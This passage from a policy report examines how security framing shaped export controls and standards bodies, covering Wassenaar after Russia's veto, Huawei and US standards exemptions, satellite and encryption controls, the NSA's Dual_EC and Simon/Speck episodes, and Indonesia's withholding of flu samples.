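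Once an organisation is on the list, exporters usually need a licence to send it almost anything that falls under US export rules. This includes ordinary technology that they could share with most other foreigners without a licence, so whether it is legal to say something in a meeting can depend on who is present.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a closed, informal group that kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Members agreed on common lists, and any of them could object when another wanted to sell a listed item to the East.

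CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, reports that governments wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market. CoCom's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993 and agreed on one in December 1995. The Wassenaar Arrangement adopted its founding document in July 1996, with Russia as a member.

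Under Wassenaar, members no longer need each other's consent to grant a licence, but they decide by consensus what goes on the common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, so any one of them can block an addition. They also exchange information about transfers. The official aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms, wherever they occur. The members had replaced a threat framing, which named an adversary, with something closer to a risk framing.

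### The stall after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments were trying to keep advanced technology from a state whose consent they needed to update the list. The law firm Hogan Lovells says in *EU updates dual-use control list* that Russia has since used its veto to block updates.

The veto did not stop all work. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed", but the pandemic had prevented full meetings since 2019, so Russia may not have been the only cause of delay. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) both recorded that members had updated the lists. However, the European Commission (2025) said in an explanatory memorandum that Russia's behaviour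 had made agreement difficult and so kept the number of changes in 2024 small.

Members still agreed on some subjects in 2025. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), they revised control list entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed certain temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. Russia remained one of the 42 members.

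Governments that wanted to go further acted outside the consensus. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden adopted national lists covering certain emerging technologies. Hogan Lovells notes that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reports that EU ministers then committed to work on a common solution that would put the controls Russia was blocking into EU law. US and European officials also discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea described as "Wassenaar minus one" in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

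The EU got around the veto without leaving Wassenaar. On 23 May 2025, its member states told the Commission that they had all accepted commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". That phrase appears to matter legally, because the Commission updates the EU control list to reflect commitments that member states accept as members of such regimes. The new list took effect in November 2025. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites the Financial Times as reporting that the Commission had not acted without international consensus since the invasion began.

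The Commission did the same the following year. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September 2026 update combined changes agreed in the international regimes with additional commitments by EU states. The update added certain chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. It took effect on 20 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a notice from a customs software supplier.

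National dual-use control lists still exist alongside the common EU list. The Commission publishes the national lists together so that one member state can require licences for items on another's list, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

Wassenaar's members have therefore stayed but moved disputed items to another forum. They have partly lost a compliance tool, the common list that all 42 governments have agreed to apply. When only some governments control an item, a buyer may be able to get it from a supplier in a country that doesn't control it. Moving items elsewhere has also reduced the pressure to repair Wassenaar. Yet the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments, and took this as a sign that many states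 still value them.

The move was still in place in November 2026, with Wassenaar's next full meeting due in December. It came about because the war changed Russia's relationship with the governments whose proposals it could block. A new security label is a poor explanation, since Wassenaar had dealt with military technology from the start.

### Huawei and the standards meetings

The bodies that write technical standards are more like ordinary cooperative forums. A standard is a set of agreed specifications that lets products from different companies work together, as phones and mobile networks do. Engineers from competing companies propose text, test each other's ideas and try to reach consensus. Their companies also have money at stake, because a company that holds patents essential to a standard can charge others that use it. According to CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting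 Activities*, a 2022 analysis from a Washington think tank, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei held more such patents for 5G than any other firm.

On 16 May 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. At about the same time, President Trump invoked emergency economic powers to keep telecommunications equipment linked to a "foreign adversary" out of the US market. Huawei took part in hundreds of standards bodies, so American companies had to ask whether their engineers could speak freely in front of its employees.

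The government recognised at least part of the problem almost immediately, and on 22 May it issued a temporary licence that, among other things, allowed companies to work with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised bodies. The licence did not cover every kind of technical exchange, and the first public dispute was about academic journals.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society based in New York, publishes journals and develops standards, including those for Wi-Fi. An email telling its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers spread on Chinese social media. Editage's *IEEE revokes shortlived ban on Huawei employees from peer reviewing manuscripts* (2019) reports that the IEEE confirmed the restriction on 29 May. The IEEE's reasoning, quoted in cur.at's *No ban*, was that US rules limited what Huawei employees could do in activities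 "not generally open to the public", which included parts of peer review. Manuscripts under review, unlike published articles, usually aren't public.

Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees* reports that Chinese scientists objected strongly and that the China Computer Federation said it would suspend its dealings with the IEEE. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June. In *A message from the IEEE President*, José Moura (2019) explained that the IEEE had wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk and had since obtained clarification from the US government.

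The clarification gave the IEEE legal cover, but the backlash may have made that cover more urgent to obtain. South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees peer review process* (2019) emphasises the protests, while Moura's letter focuses more on the talks with Washington. The two explanations are compatible. The restriction lasted only a few days and came from a private organisation's reading of the rules.

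Standards bodies waited much longer for an answer. In August 2019, the government added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list and removed the 5G provision from the temporary licence, saying existing rules were enough. It also posted an advisory opinion on how the rules for published information applied to Huawei, but later withdrew it. Gesmer Updegrove, a law firm that advises standards bodies, helped clients change their procedures so that Huawei could attend without exposing others to liability. Some clients adopted processes they would not otherwise have thought necessary.

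### Three exemptions in four years

In June 2020, the Commerce Department issued an exemption for standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) noted that Huawei was still active in many important standards bodies in which American companies also took part. The department's announcement, *Commerce Clears Way for U.S. Companies*, promised a return to the "status quo ante" for this work, but not for commercial dealings.

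It took two more rules to get close to that promise. The table shows how the terms changed.

| | June 2020 | September 2022 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could receive the technology | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Organisations across the Entity List, but only where the licence requirement came from the list's main legal provision | Any listed organisation, whatever the ground for the licence requirement |
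| What companies could share | Technology on no control list, or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons | The same, plus software in those categories and specified encryption technology and software | No change |
| Which work qualified | Developing or revising a standard in a body that met a federal definition | Developing, adopting or applying a voluntary standard intended for publication | The same, plus clearer cover for standards already published and for mandatory ones |

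The first exemption was too narrow because engineers in a meeting often couldn't tell whether another listed company was present. The bureau received 22 relevant comments on it, one from an individual, three from companies and 18 from associations and industry organisations. All the commenters generally supported it, but most said it had not removed the uncertainty. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) wrote that the Entity List had particularly affected its members because so many of them were active in standards bodies. ATIS (2020), a US telecommunications standards body, stressed that its standards, some adapted from global specifications, had helped the United States lead in 5G.

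In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its exemption for standards work to the whole Entity List and defined it by the kind of work, regardless of the type of organization doing it. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove welcomed the rule, which gave commenters almost everything they had requested, but it was still unclear whether a standard available only to an organization's members counted as published.

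A larger gap soon became apparent, because the 2022 exemption did not cover more than 400 organisations that the bureau had added to the list under other legal provisions since June 2020. *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) closed this gap by taking qualifying exchanges out of the export rules altogether, instead of waiving the need for a licence.

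The July 2024 measure is formally an interim final rule, though the bureau sometimes calls it a "final rule." It took effect immediately, and the bureau accepted comments until September. No permanent version appears to have replaced it. The exemption is in force, but the government can still revise it.

The rule covers only work on a standard that someone has published or intends to publish, and it does not let companies share more tightly controlled technology. A private conversation with a Huawei engineer about something other than the standard may still need a licence.

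### What participation was lost

In its 2024 rule, the bureau wrote that American companies had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, partly because of listed organisations other than Huawei. It added that these bodies had begun to see the United States as a less suitable place to meet, because export controls made meetings there less open.

Export controls continued to discourage some participation in standards work after the 2022 exemption. Of the nine relevant comments the bureau received on that rule, six raised this concern. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another commenter warned that international bodies would have to separate standards work from their other activities and monitor what members said to each other.

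Testing was another difficulty. At a "plugfest", competing manufacturers connect their products, often before release, to find out why they don't work together. Because the products may still be secret, the manufacturers keep the results confidential, which makes it harder to rely on an exemption for public information. Other commenters feared that a company excluded from a forum might work on a competing standard and not warn the forum about security flaws it had discovered.

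The rules describe lost participation but don't count missed meetings or withheld proposals. Most of the commenters wanted fewer restrictions, so they had reason to emphasize the harm. But they probably didn't invent the problem, because the agency that had imposed the controls accepted their main complaint and changed its rules three times. Better evidence would compare how many technical proposals American companies submitted before and after May 2019, in bodies with and without Huawei.

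### Why the government gave the forum back

Officials still treated standards as a security matter. They argued in both 2022 and 2024 that any obstacle to American participation itself threatened national security, because if American engineers stayed away, other countries would write the standards and American companies would have to build products to foreign specifications. The bureau judged this danger greater than the risk of letting listed companies hear about low-level technology.

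The Commerce Department had commercial reasons too, and security language may have made an exemption for industry easier to defend. US export-control law treats technological leadership as necessary to national security. Still, the episode shows that officials can return an issue to a cooperative forum without dropping the security frame. This is closest to what Hansen calls replacement, since fear of foreign-led standards displaced fear of what Huawei might learn in meetings. The match is imperfect because Huawei stayed on the Entity List.

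The listing very probably caused the loss of participation. On 15 May 2019, an American engineer could discuss ordinary technology with a Huawei colleague. A day later the same discussion might have needed a licence, although the technology had not changed. High stakes may explain why the government listed Huawei, but they don't explain why companies fell silent in forums that the government wanted them to attend.

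A legal designation backed by penalties deterred the companies, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of security speeches alone. A public emergency measure began the process, as the Copenhagen School would expect. The withdrawal followed the Paris School's pattern, in which lawyers and compliance staff make many cautious decisions and nobody orders a boycott. Companies stayed in the standards system but withheld information or participation.

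The Entity List, an economic tool, remained available to the United States throughout. But the United States partly lost the forum's ability to share technical information and expose problems to review. It recovered most of this by writing an exception for the forum into the penalty. An AI agreement that used company blacklists to punish violations would probably need a similar exception from the start, or it could drive away the engineers who check whether members comply.

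The precedent is encouraging mainly for low-level technical work. Governments would find it harder to grant an exemption for meetings where the useful information is sensitive, and an industry that wanted fewer meetings with its rivals would not lobby for one.

### Satellites on the munitions list

The same change took longer for American commercial satellites. In 1996, President Clinton moved communications satellites from the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons, to the Commerce Department's controls on dual-use goods. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite had crashed just after launch. Engineers from American satellite companies helped investigate the failure, and members of Congress came to believe that this help could improve Chinese missiles. Congress ordered commercial satellites back onto the munitions list, effective March 1999.

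Manufacturers then needed arms-export licences for satellites, many of their parts and much of the technical discussion with foreign customers. European companies responded by offering satellites without American components that needed such licences, and Chinese rockets launched some of these satellites.

American manufacturers later lost market share, but the controls were only one possible cause. Their share had been unusually high in the late 1990s because they had built large groups of satellites for telephone networks. Several of those networks then went bankrupt, the telecommunications boom ended, and European manufacturers became stronger competitors. The sale of satellites without American parts is good evidence that American companies lost some orders because of the controls, but we can't tell from the fall in market share how many.

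Of the four forms of withdrawal, this is closest to moving an issue to another forum, though the issue moved between two departments of one government. Other members of Wassenaar continued to treat commercial satellites as dual-use goods. The United States also lost an economic tool. In the 1990s, American officials pressing China to limit its missile exports could offer or withhold permission for Chinese launches. After 1999, granting permission was no longer politically possible, so they couldn't offer it as a reward.

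The reversal took 15 years, partly because Congress had put the classification into law. In 2012, the Defense and State Departments concluded that most commercial communications satellites could return to civilian controls without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the president's authority to move them, and the new classification took effect in 2014. Controls on space goods have continued to loosen, including through an interim rule in October 2024 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*).

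Most other customers regained easier access to American satellites, but Congress kept the ban on exports to China, whose behaviour the old permissions had been meant to influence.

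## Encryption from munition to civilian standard

Encryption and commercial satellites both left the US munitions list in 1996, but only satellites were put back. Congress pressed for tighter control of satellites and looser control of encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own, kept its interest in encryption after the rules changed. It also took part in the civilian bodies that write encryption standards, and it lost so much trust through its conduct there that some of America's closest allies helped defeat two of its designs.

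### Control through export rules

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, governments were almost the only buyers of encryption equipment, and the United States classed all of it as munitions. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) trace how this policy worked and why it collapsed. Both were then employees of Sun Microsystems, which exported computers and had an interest in looser rules.

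A company exporting a munition needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take months, and software companies that sold through resellers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same product from another country.

The rules weakened encryption inside the United States as well. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building a weak version for export and a stronger one for home was expensive, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the effect on foreigners, because a law restricting encryption at home seemed unattainable.

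The NSA had already tried to restrict research. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned the IEEE that a talk by Stanford researchers might violate export law. The researchers consulted university lawyers and gave the talk. The agency also hoped an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publishing, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment.

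Officials never found a good way to separate military from civilian encryption. They first tried to separate them by strength, but a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

### The Clipper chip

The strength of a well-designed encryption system depends on the length of its key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. In 1992, the NSA agreed to quick export approval for certain products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. The US government's civilian standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), used 56 bits, which made it about 65,000 times harder to break.

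In 1993, the Clinton administration proposed to replace DES with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Each chip would have its own built-in key, and the government would keep a copy, split between two federal agencies. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority could collect both halves and decrypt the calls.

Officials justified such access by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau observe that most American interception was aimed at other countries, many of them friendly, which officials could hardly say in public. The focus on crime unintentionally steered proposals toward court-ordered access to particular people's messages, which was what the police needed. Intelligence agencies wanted to monitor communications broadly and secretly, and they defended the proposals less vigorously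 as the proposals moved away from that goal.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, Clipper was a securitizing move that failed with several audiences. The government adopted the standard in February 1994, but hardly anyone bought the product. Customers can reject a security measure by not buying it, without winning an argument or a vote.

Experts with access to secrets were not persuaded either. In 1996 the National Academies published a study that Congress had requested. Thirteen of the 16 panel members had security clearances, and so many were former officials that opponents of the government's policy expected the panel to support it. The panel concluded instead that "on balance, the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and recommended loosening export controls. Members of Congress introduced bills to do so, but the bills never had enough votes to override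 a veto.

### Four years of retreat

In 1996, the government moved most encryption exports from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. This changed the legal label on the same technology, but exporters gained little at first because the officials and their aims stayed the same. Licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work. In 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES products fairly freely only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for escrow.

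The administration also sought support for key escrow abroad, including an endorsement from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In March 1997, the OECD adopted guidelines on cryptography policy which accepted that governments might provide for lawful access to encrypted data but did not call on them to do so. The guidelines favoured users' free choice of methods and market-led development. They were not binding, but American officials could no longer present escrow as an emerging international norm.

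In December 1998, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed not to control mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control stronger ones. Diffie and Landau call the agreement a coup for the Clinton administration. But each government applied the control list at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption exports before.

European cooperation weakened after reports about Echelon, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking allies. A study for the European Parliament described how Echelon targeted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying for its companies, which the US government denied. European encryption policies had ranged from no controls in Denmark to strict ones in France, but governments now agreed that they needed strong encryption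 to protect themselves.

In September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the United States would largely stop using key length to decide what companies could export. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies export retail products almost freely after a single government review, which was supposed to take no more than 30 days. People who published source code only had to notify the government.

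That June, the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States adopted similar terms in July. American officials kept tighter controls on many sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting large communications networks, which were the main targets of American interception. This partial reversal resembles Hansen's change through stabilization, since officials stopped treating ordinary encryption as a danger while the spying that had motivated the controls continued.

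### Why the controls fell

The growth of online commerce created the demand for encryption and is part of any explanation of the reversal, but that demand had been growing for years. Pressure from Congress better explains why the government gave way in September 1999. A bill to loosen the controls had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to a vote. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular.

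Companies in Europe and Asia were ready to sell encryption that American companies could not, which strengthened the American industry's case in Washington. The European decision of June 2000 probably caused the American one of July, which covered nearly the same countries.

The courts added pressure but never settled whether export controls on encryption code were lawful. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that the controls violated his right to publish the code of an encryption program he had written. He won in a district court and again on appeal, but the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government then issued its new rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

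An earlier case had shown how awkward enforcement could be. A grand jury investigated Philip Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it.

Open-source software made control even harder. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. The government also had its own reason to relax the export rules. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, which would not be secure enough while the rules discouraged strong encryption.

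None of these explanations requires the security stakes to have fallen. Strong encryption interfered with interception more in 2000 than in 1990 because far more people used it. But restricting it had also become more costly and less effective.

The new policy survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few weeks after them, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea. Diffie and Landau titled an article on the subject *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Gregg's proposal failed even though terrorism had just become the leading security issue in American politics and almost any measure against it had an audience.

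### An open contest and a hidden trapdoor

Governments still had to agree on which encryption to use, and they did this through standards bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the US Commerce Department, chose the successor to DES in an open competition. In 1997, it invited cryptographers from any country to submit designs. It published fifteen candidates, let researchers try to break them and discuss the results at public conferences, and cut the list to five. In 2000, it chose a design by two Belgians, now known as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The NSA tested the candidates too, but anyone who distrusted its opinion could consult a large body of independent analysis.

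The history of Dual_EC_DRBG was very different. NSA experts designed this random-number generator, a program that produces the unpredictable numbers that other software uses to make keys. If an outsider can predict those numbers, even strong-looking encryption built on them is worthless.

The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. The mathematics of such curves makes it easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step, in simplified form, the generator:

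1. computes the point sQ and releases most of its horizontal coordinate as output;
2. computes the point sP and keeps its horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

An observer who sees the output should learn nothing useful about s. But suppose that whoever chose the points made P equal to d times Q and kept the number d. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

That person can reconstruct sQ from a single output and multiply it by d to get the next secret number, which reveals every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, so reconstructing sQ means trying about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether someone kept d.

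The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved the generator in November 2005, before NIST did. iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, a 2017 Reuters investigation, describes internal NSA documents that called the approval a success and explained how the agency had guided the proposal through four ISO meetings. Mathematicians in private industry showed in 2007 that the design could contain a trapdoor, but the standards stayed in place until 2013. That year, Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's work, including requests for money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems".

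ISO and other bodies then withdrew their approval, and Stars and Stripes (2022) dates the end of the federal standard to 2014. The forum had therefore failed for eight years, and the warning was public for the last six. Criticism became effective only after a leak, not the forum's own review, gave people evidence of intent.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two more of its designs, Simon and Speck, in 2013, a few months before the distrust peaked. Both are block ciphers, which encrypt data in pieces of a fixed size, and both are meant for small, cheap devices. In October 2014 the NSA proposed them to the cryptography committee run jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

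ISO approval has commercial value. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, point out that world trade rules encourage governments to base technical requirements on international standards. A country that blocks products because it dislikes their cipher has a weaker case under those rules if ISO has approved the cipher. The NSA also wanted companies that sell to the US government to build Simon and Speck into their products, and expected more of them to do so if the ciphers were global standards.

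Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx took part in the committee's work, and Ashur, who represented Belgium, campaigned against the proposal. Their account is an opponent's, but the votes and the committee's written reasons support its outline.

Germany and Norway objected first, while Russia joined the United States in supporting the ciphers. Japan and Israel later opposed them too. A theory of rivalry would not predict this, since some of America's closest partners resisted and Russia did not. In an email to other cryptographers, a German delegate asked how companies could trust algorithms from a source that had recently compromised ISO's security standards. At a meeting in Jaipur in 2015, an NSA official called Dual_EC the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and suggested moving on.

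The critics mainly asked for a design rationale, in which designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried. Cryptographers normally publish one with a new cipher. The NSA's representatives said at Jaipur that providing it was not the designers' job. They were also editors of the draft standard, so they were in charge of answering objections to their own work.

In the spring of 2017, after losing a vote, the agency dropped all versions with blocks shorter than 128 bits, the weakest ones, and offered a written rationale. *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, a blog post from the Berlin business school ESMT, dismissed both concessions as minor, because the short versions were already below modern standards and the rationale mostly summarised other people's research.

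The dispute then centred on the number of rounds, meaning how many times a block cipher repeats the same scrambling step. The security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. In its document, the NSA put the margin at about 30% on average and more than 25% in every case. Committee members used figures from the same document to calculate margins between 12.5% and 27.8% for most versions of Simon and no higher than 18.2% for any version of Speck. The NSA replied that they had misread a deliberately cautious estimate, which it then lowered.

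Committee members also asked the NSA whether it had known in 2013 about the attacks that academics published later, and whether it knew of any others. Its representatives refused to answer either question. This is the fourth form of withdrawal, staying while withholding information. The committee could respond by voting the draft down, since a draft needed the approval of about two-thirds of the countries voting, not counting abstentions, to advance.

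| Ballot | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Summer 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot met the threshold, but the objections continued and the committee ordered a third. Delegates from 16 countries then met in Wuhan in April 2018. Eight voted to cancel the project, four to continue and four abstained. The committee wrote that its experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and that the designers had refused requests for more information. It added that this was not a judgement on the quality of the ciphers.

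The NSA may have been telling the truth about the strength of Simon and Speck. Neal Ziring, one of the agency's technical directors, called them "good block ciphers with solid security", according to Tech Monitor. Schneier (2018), in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO*, doubted that they contained a backdoor, although seven months earlier he had said he did not trust the agency. Even Ashur and Luykx questioned whether anyone could hide a backdoor in a block cipher. The designer would in effect have to turn the cipher into a public-key system, with one secret for users and another for the designer. That would be hard to conceal in Simon and Speck, which consist of a few very simple operations.

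### What the refusal cost

The committee therefore punished the NSA for its record and its silence, without proof of a defect. This was a fairly pure reputational penalty, and it denied the agency the international approval it had sought for three and a half years. Because the NSA is a spy agency, other delegates wanted more evidence than they might have asked of a university. The case counts against any claim that security involvement always disables reputational tools.

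The outcome depended heavily on the setting. The United States needed the committee's approval and had no veto. Anyone could examine the ciphers, so critics could keep producing results while the designers stayed silent. It also helped that other security-minded states set a different example. The committee had handled Russian and Chinese ciphers with less conflict, and in Twitter posts quoted by Tech Monitor, Ashur wrote that the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative in answering concerns.

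The result was also close, and the draft would have passed the threshold if one country had changed sides in the last ballot. Ashur and Luykx describe a process that favoured the proposal, in which objectors bore the burden of proof and many countries lacked the expertise to judge. The agency lost nothing it already had, since it could still use the ciphers in its own systems. A government asked to give up a weapon or a lead in technology would have much more reason to endure the criticism.

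### Post-quantum standards

The next round of standards shows whether the damage lasted. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key methods that protect most internet traffic. In 2016, NIST opened another international contest, for "post-quantum" methods that such a computer could not break. The contest began with 69 viable submissions, according to ITPro Today's *NSA Says 'No Backdoor' for Spies in New US Encryption Scheme*.

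The NSA had secret designs but did not enter them. Instead, it tried to break the candidates and published its opinion of them. The scandal may have had little to do with this restraint, since Schneier (2022), in *The NSA Says that There are No Known Flaws in NIST's Quantum-Resistant Algorithms*, notes that the agency had tested the AES candidates the same way. NIST changed more visibly. Bernstein (2023), the former Berkeley student, now a prominent cryptographer, quotes a NIST official saying in 2020 that the institute keeps all outsiders, including the NSA, out of its decisions.

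According to NIST's *PQC Standardization Process* (2017, since updated), the institute published three post-quantum standards in August 2024 and chose a further method in March 2025. In 2026 it moved nine more digital signature designs to another round of public review. Research teams from many countries, including China, took part. Yuchen Wang, in *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo*, credits Jintai Ding, of a university in Suzhou, as a co-inventor of ML-KEM, the NIST standard for agreeing on keys. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) ask why NIST remained a successful international supplier of cryptography after Dual_EC. One plausible answer is that other countries blamed the NSA more than NIST and could check NIST's work.

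Suspicion of the NSA has also continued at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. Participants there have been arguing over a draft that would let secure web connections use ML-KEM alone. Most current systems combine it with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. In a complaint posted on cr.yp.to (2026), Bernstein accused the NSA of trying to buy endorsement for weakened cryptography and the IETF's managers of inventing consensus. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, Dukhovni (2026) told another critic that the draft only explains how to use ML-KEM alone, for those who choose to, and does not recommend doing so.

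After a review in late 2025, the group's chairs found no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that a revised version reached the final comment stage in July 2026, after three rounds in the working group and several appeals. The old distrust has made the work slower and more bitter but has not stopped it.

China is developing its own post-quantum standards. Its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards announced a programme in February 2025, which The Quantum Insider interpreted as a move away from American leadership in *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* (2025). The institute accepted new public-key and hashing designs from October 2025 until the end of April 2026. Chen (2026), in *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*, reports that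 the Chinese cryptographer Wang Xiaoyun expects national standards within about three years. Wang argued that the mathematical structure in the international designs makes them somewhat less secure, and said that Chinese researchers prefer designs without it.

China's programme could become an example of the third form of withdrawal, moving an issue to another forum, but so far it looks more like a parallel effort. China had national ciphers long before the programme began and later took them to ISO. The Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards' *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) lists five that are in international standards, most added between 2018 and 2021. The institute presented it to the IETF in March 2026 and encouraged international cooperation on new designs.

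Chinese and American experts still work together on related technology. *China erzielt neue Fortschritte bei internationalen Standards für Quantentechnologie*, a Chinese state-media report (Wang Xuemei, 2026), describes a project on measuring single-photon devices that China, the United States and Canada proposed jointly. The ISO and IEC committee on quantum technology approved it in August 2026.

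## Biological, chemical and nuclear technology

Governments treat biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as threats to national survival, and all three depend on technology that also has civilian uses. Security framing alone therefore can't explain why international inspectors routinely visit chemical plants and nuclear sites, but nobody inspects laboratories to enforce the ban on biological weapons.

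In influenza research, by contrast, laboratories had routinely exchanged virus samples for half a century before fear of a pandemic made the samples valuable enough to withhold.

### Indonesia and the influenza network

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of influenza laboratories. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national rules on pathogen sharing, dates the network's formal start to 1952. National laboratories send viruses to a few central ones, which track how influenza is changing and give manufacturers what they need to make vaccines. No treaty required anyone to take part, and *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)* describes the network as largely informal and based on trust.

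In December 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had begun to infect people, to the WHO's influenza network. Indonesia had reported more human cases and deaths than any other country, so the network lost access to samples from the place where a pandemic seemed most likely to start. *Haggling over viruses* (Elbe, 2010) reports that the government had discovered that WHO laboratories passed its samples to Western drug companies, which developed vaccines and offered them to Indonesia at prices it considered unaffordable. WHO guidelines said that samples should not leave the network without the consent of the country that supplied them. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), WHO acknowledged that companies or researchers had also sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses.

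Indonesia remained a member of WHO but withheld its samples for most of 2007. This is the fourth form of withdrawal, staying while withholding.

### Fear and unequal access

Elbe thinks the securitization of bird flu helped cause the dispute. In 2005 and 2006, Western politicians and officials spoke of H5N1 as if it were a military danger. A British government office compared it to terrorism, and WHO was still calling it "the most feared security threat" in 2007. The alarm did some good, since governments pledged $2.7 billion and more than 140 countries drew up pandemic plans. But it also had two effects on Indonesia.

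The first was a scramble for medicine. Siti Fadilah Supari, Indonesia's health minister, wrote that when she found money in 2005 to buy the antiviral drug Tamiflu, none was left to buy. Rich countries without a single human case had stockpiled it. She expected those countries to get vaccines first too, even vaccines made from Indonesian viruses.

The second effect was to give Indonesia something to bargain with. Western governments wanted vaccines based on the Indonesian strain and had no human cases of their own to sample. Supari recalled being happy to learn how much they needed the strain, because it meant "bargaining power!"

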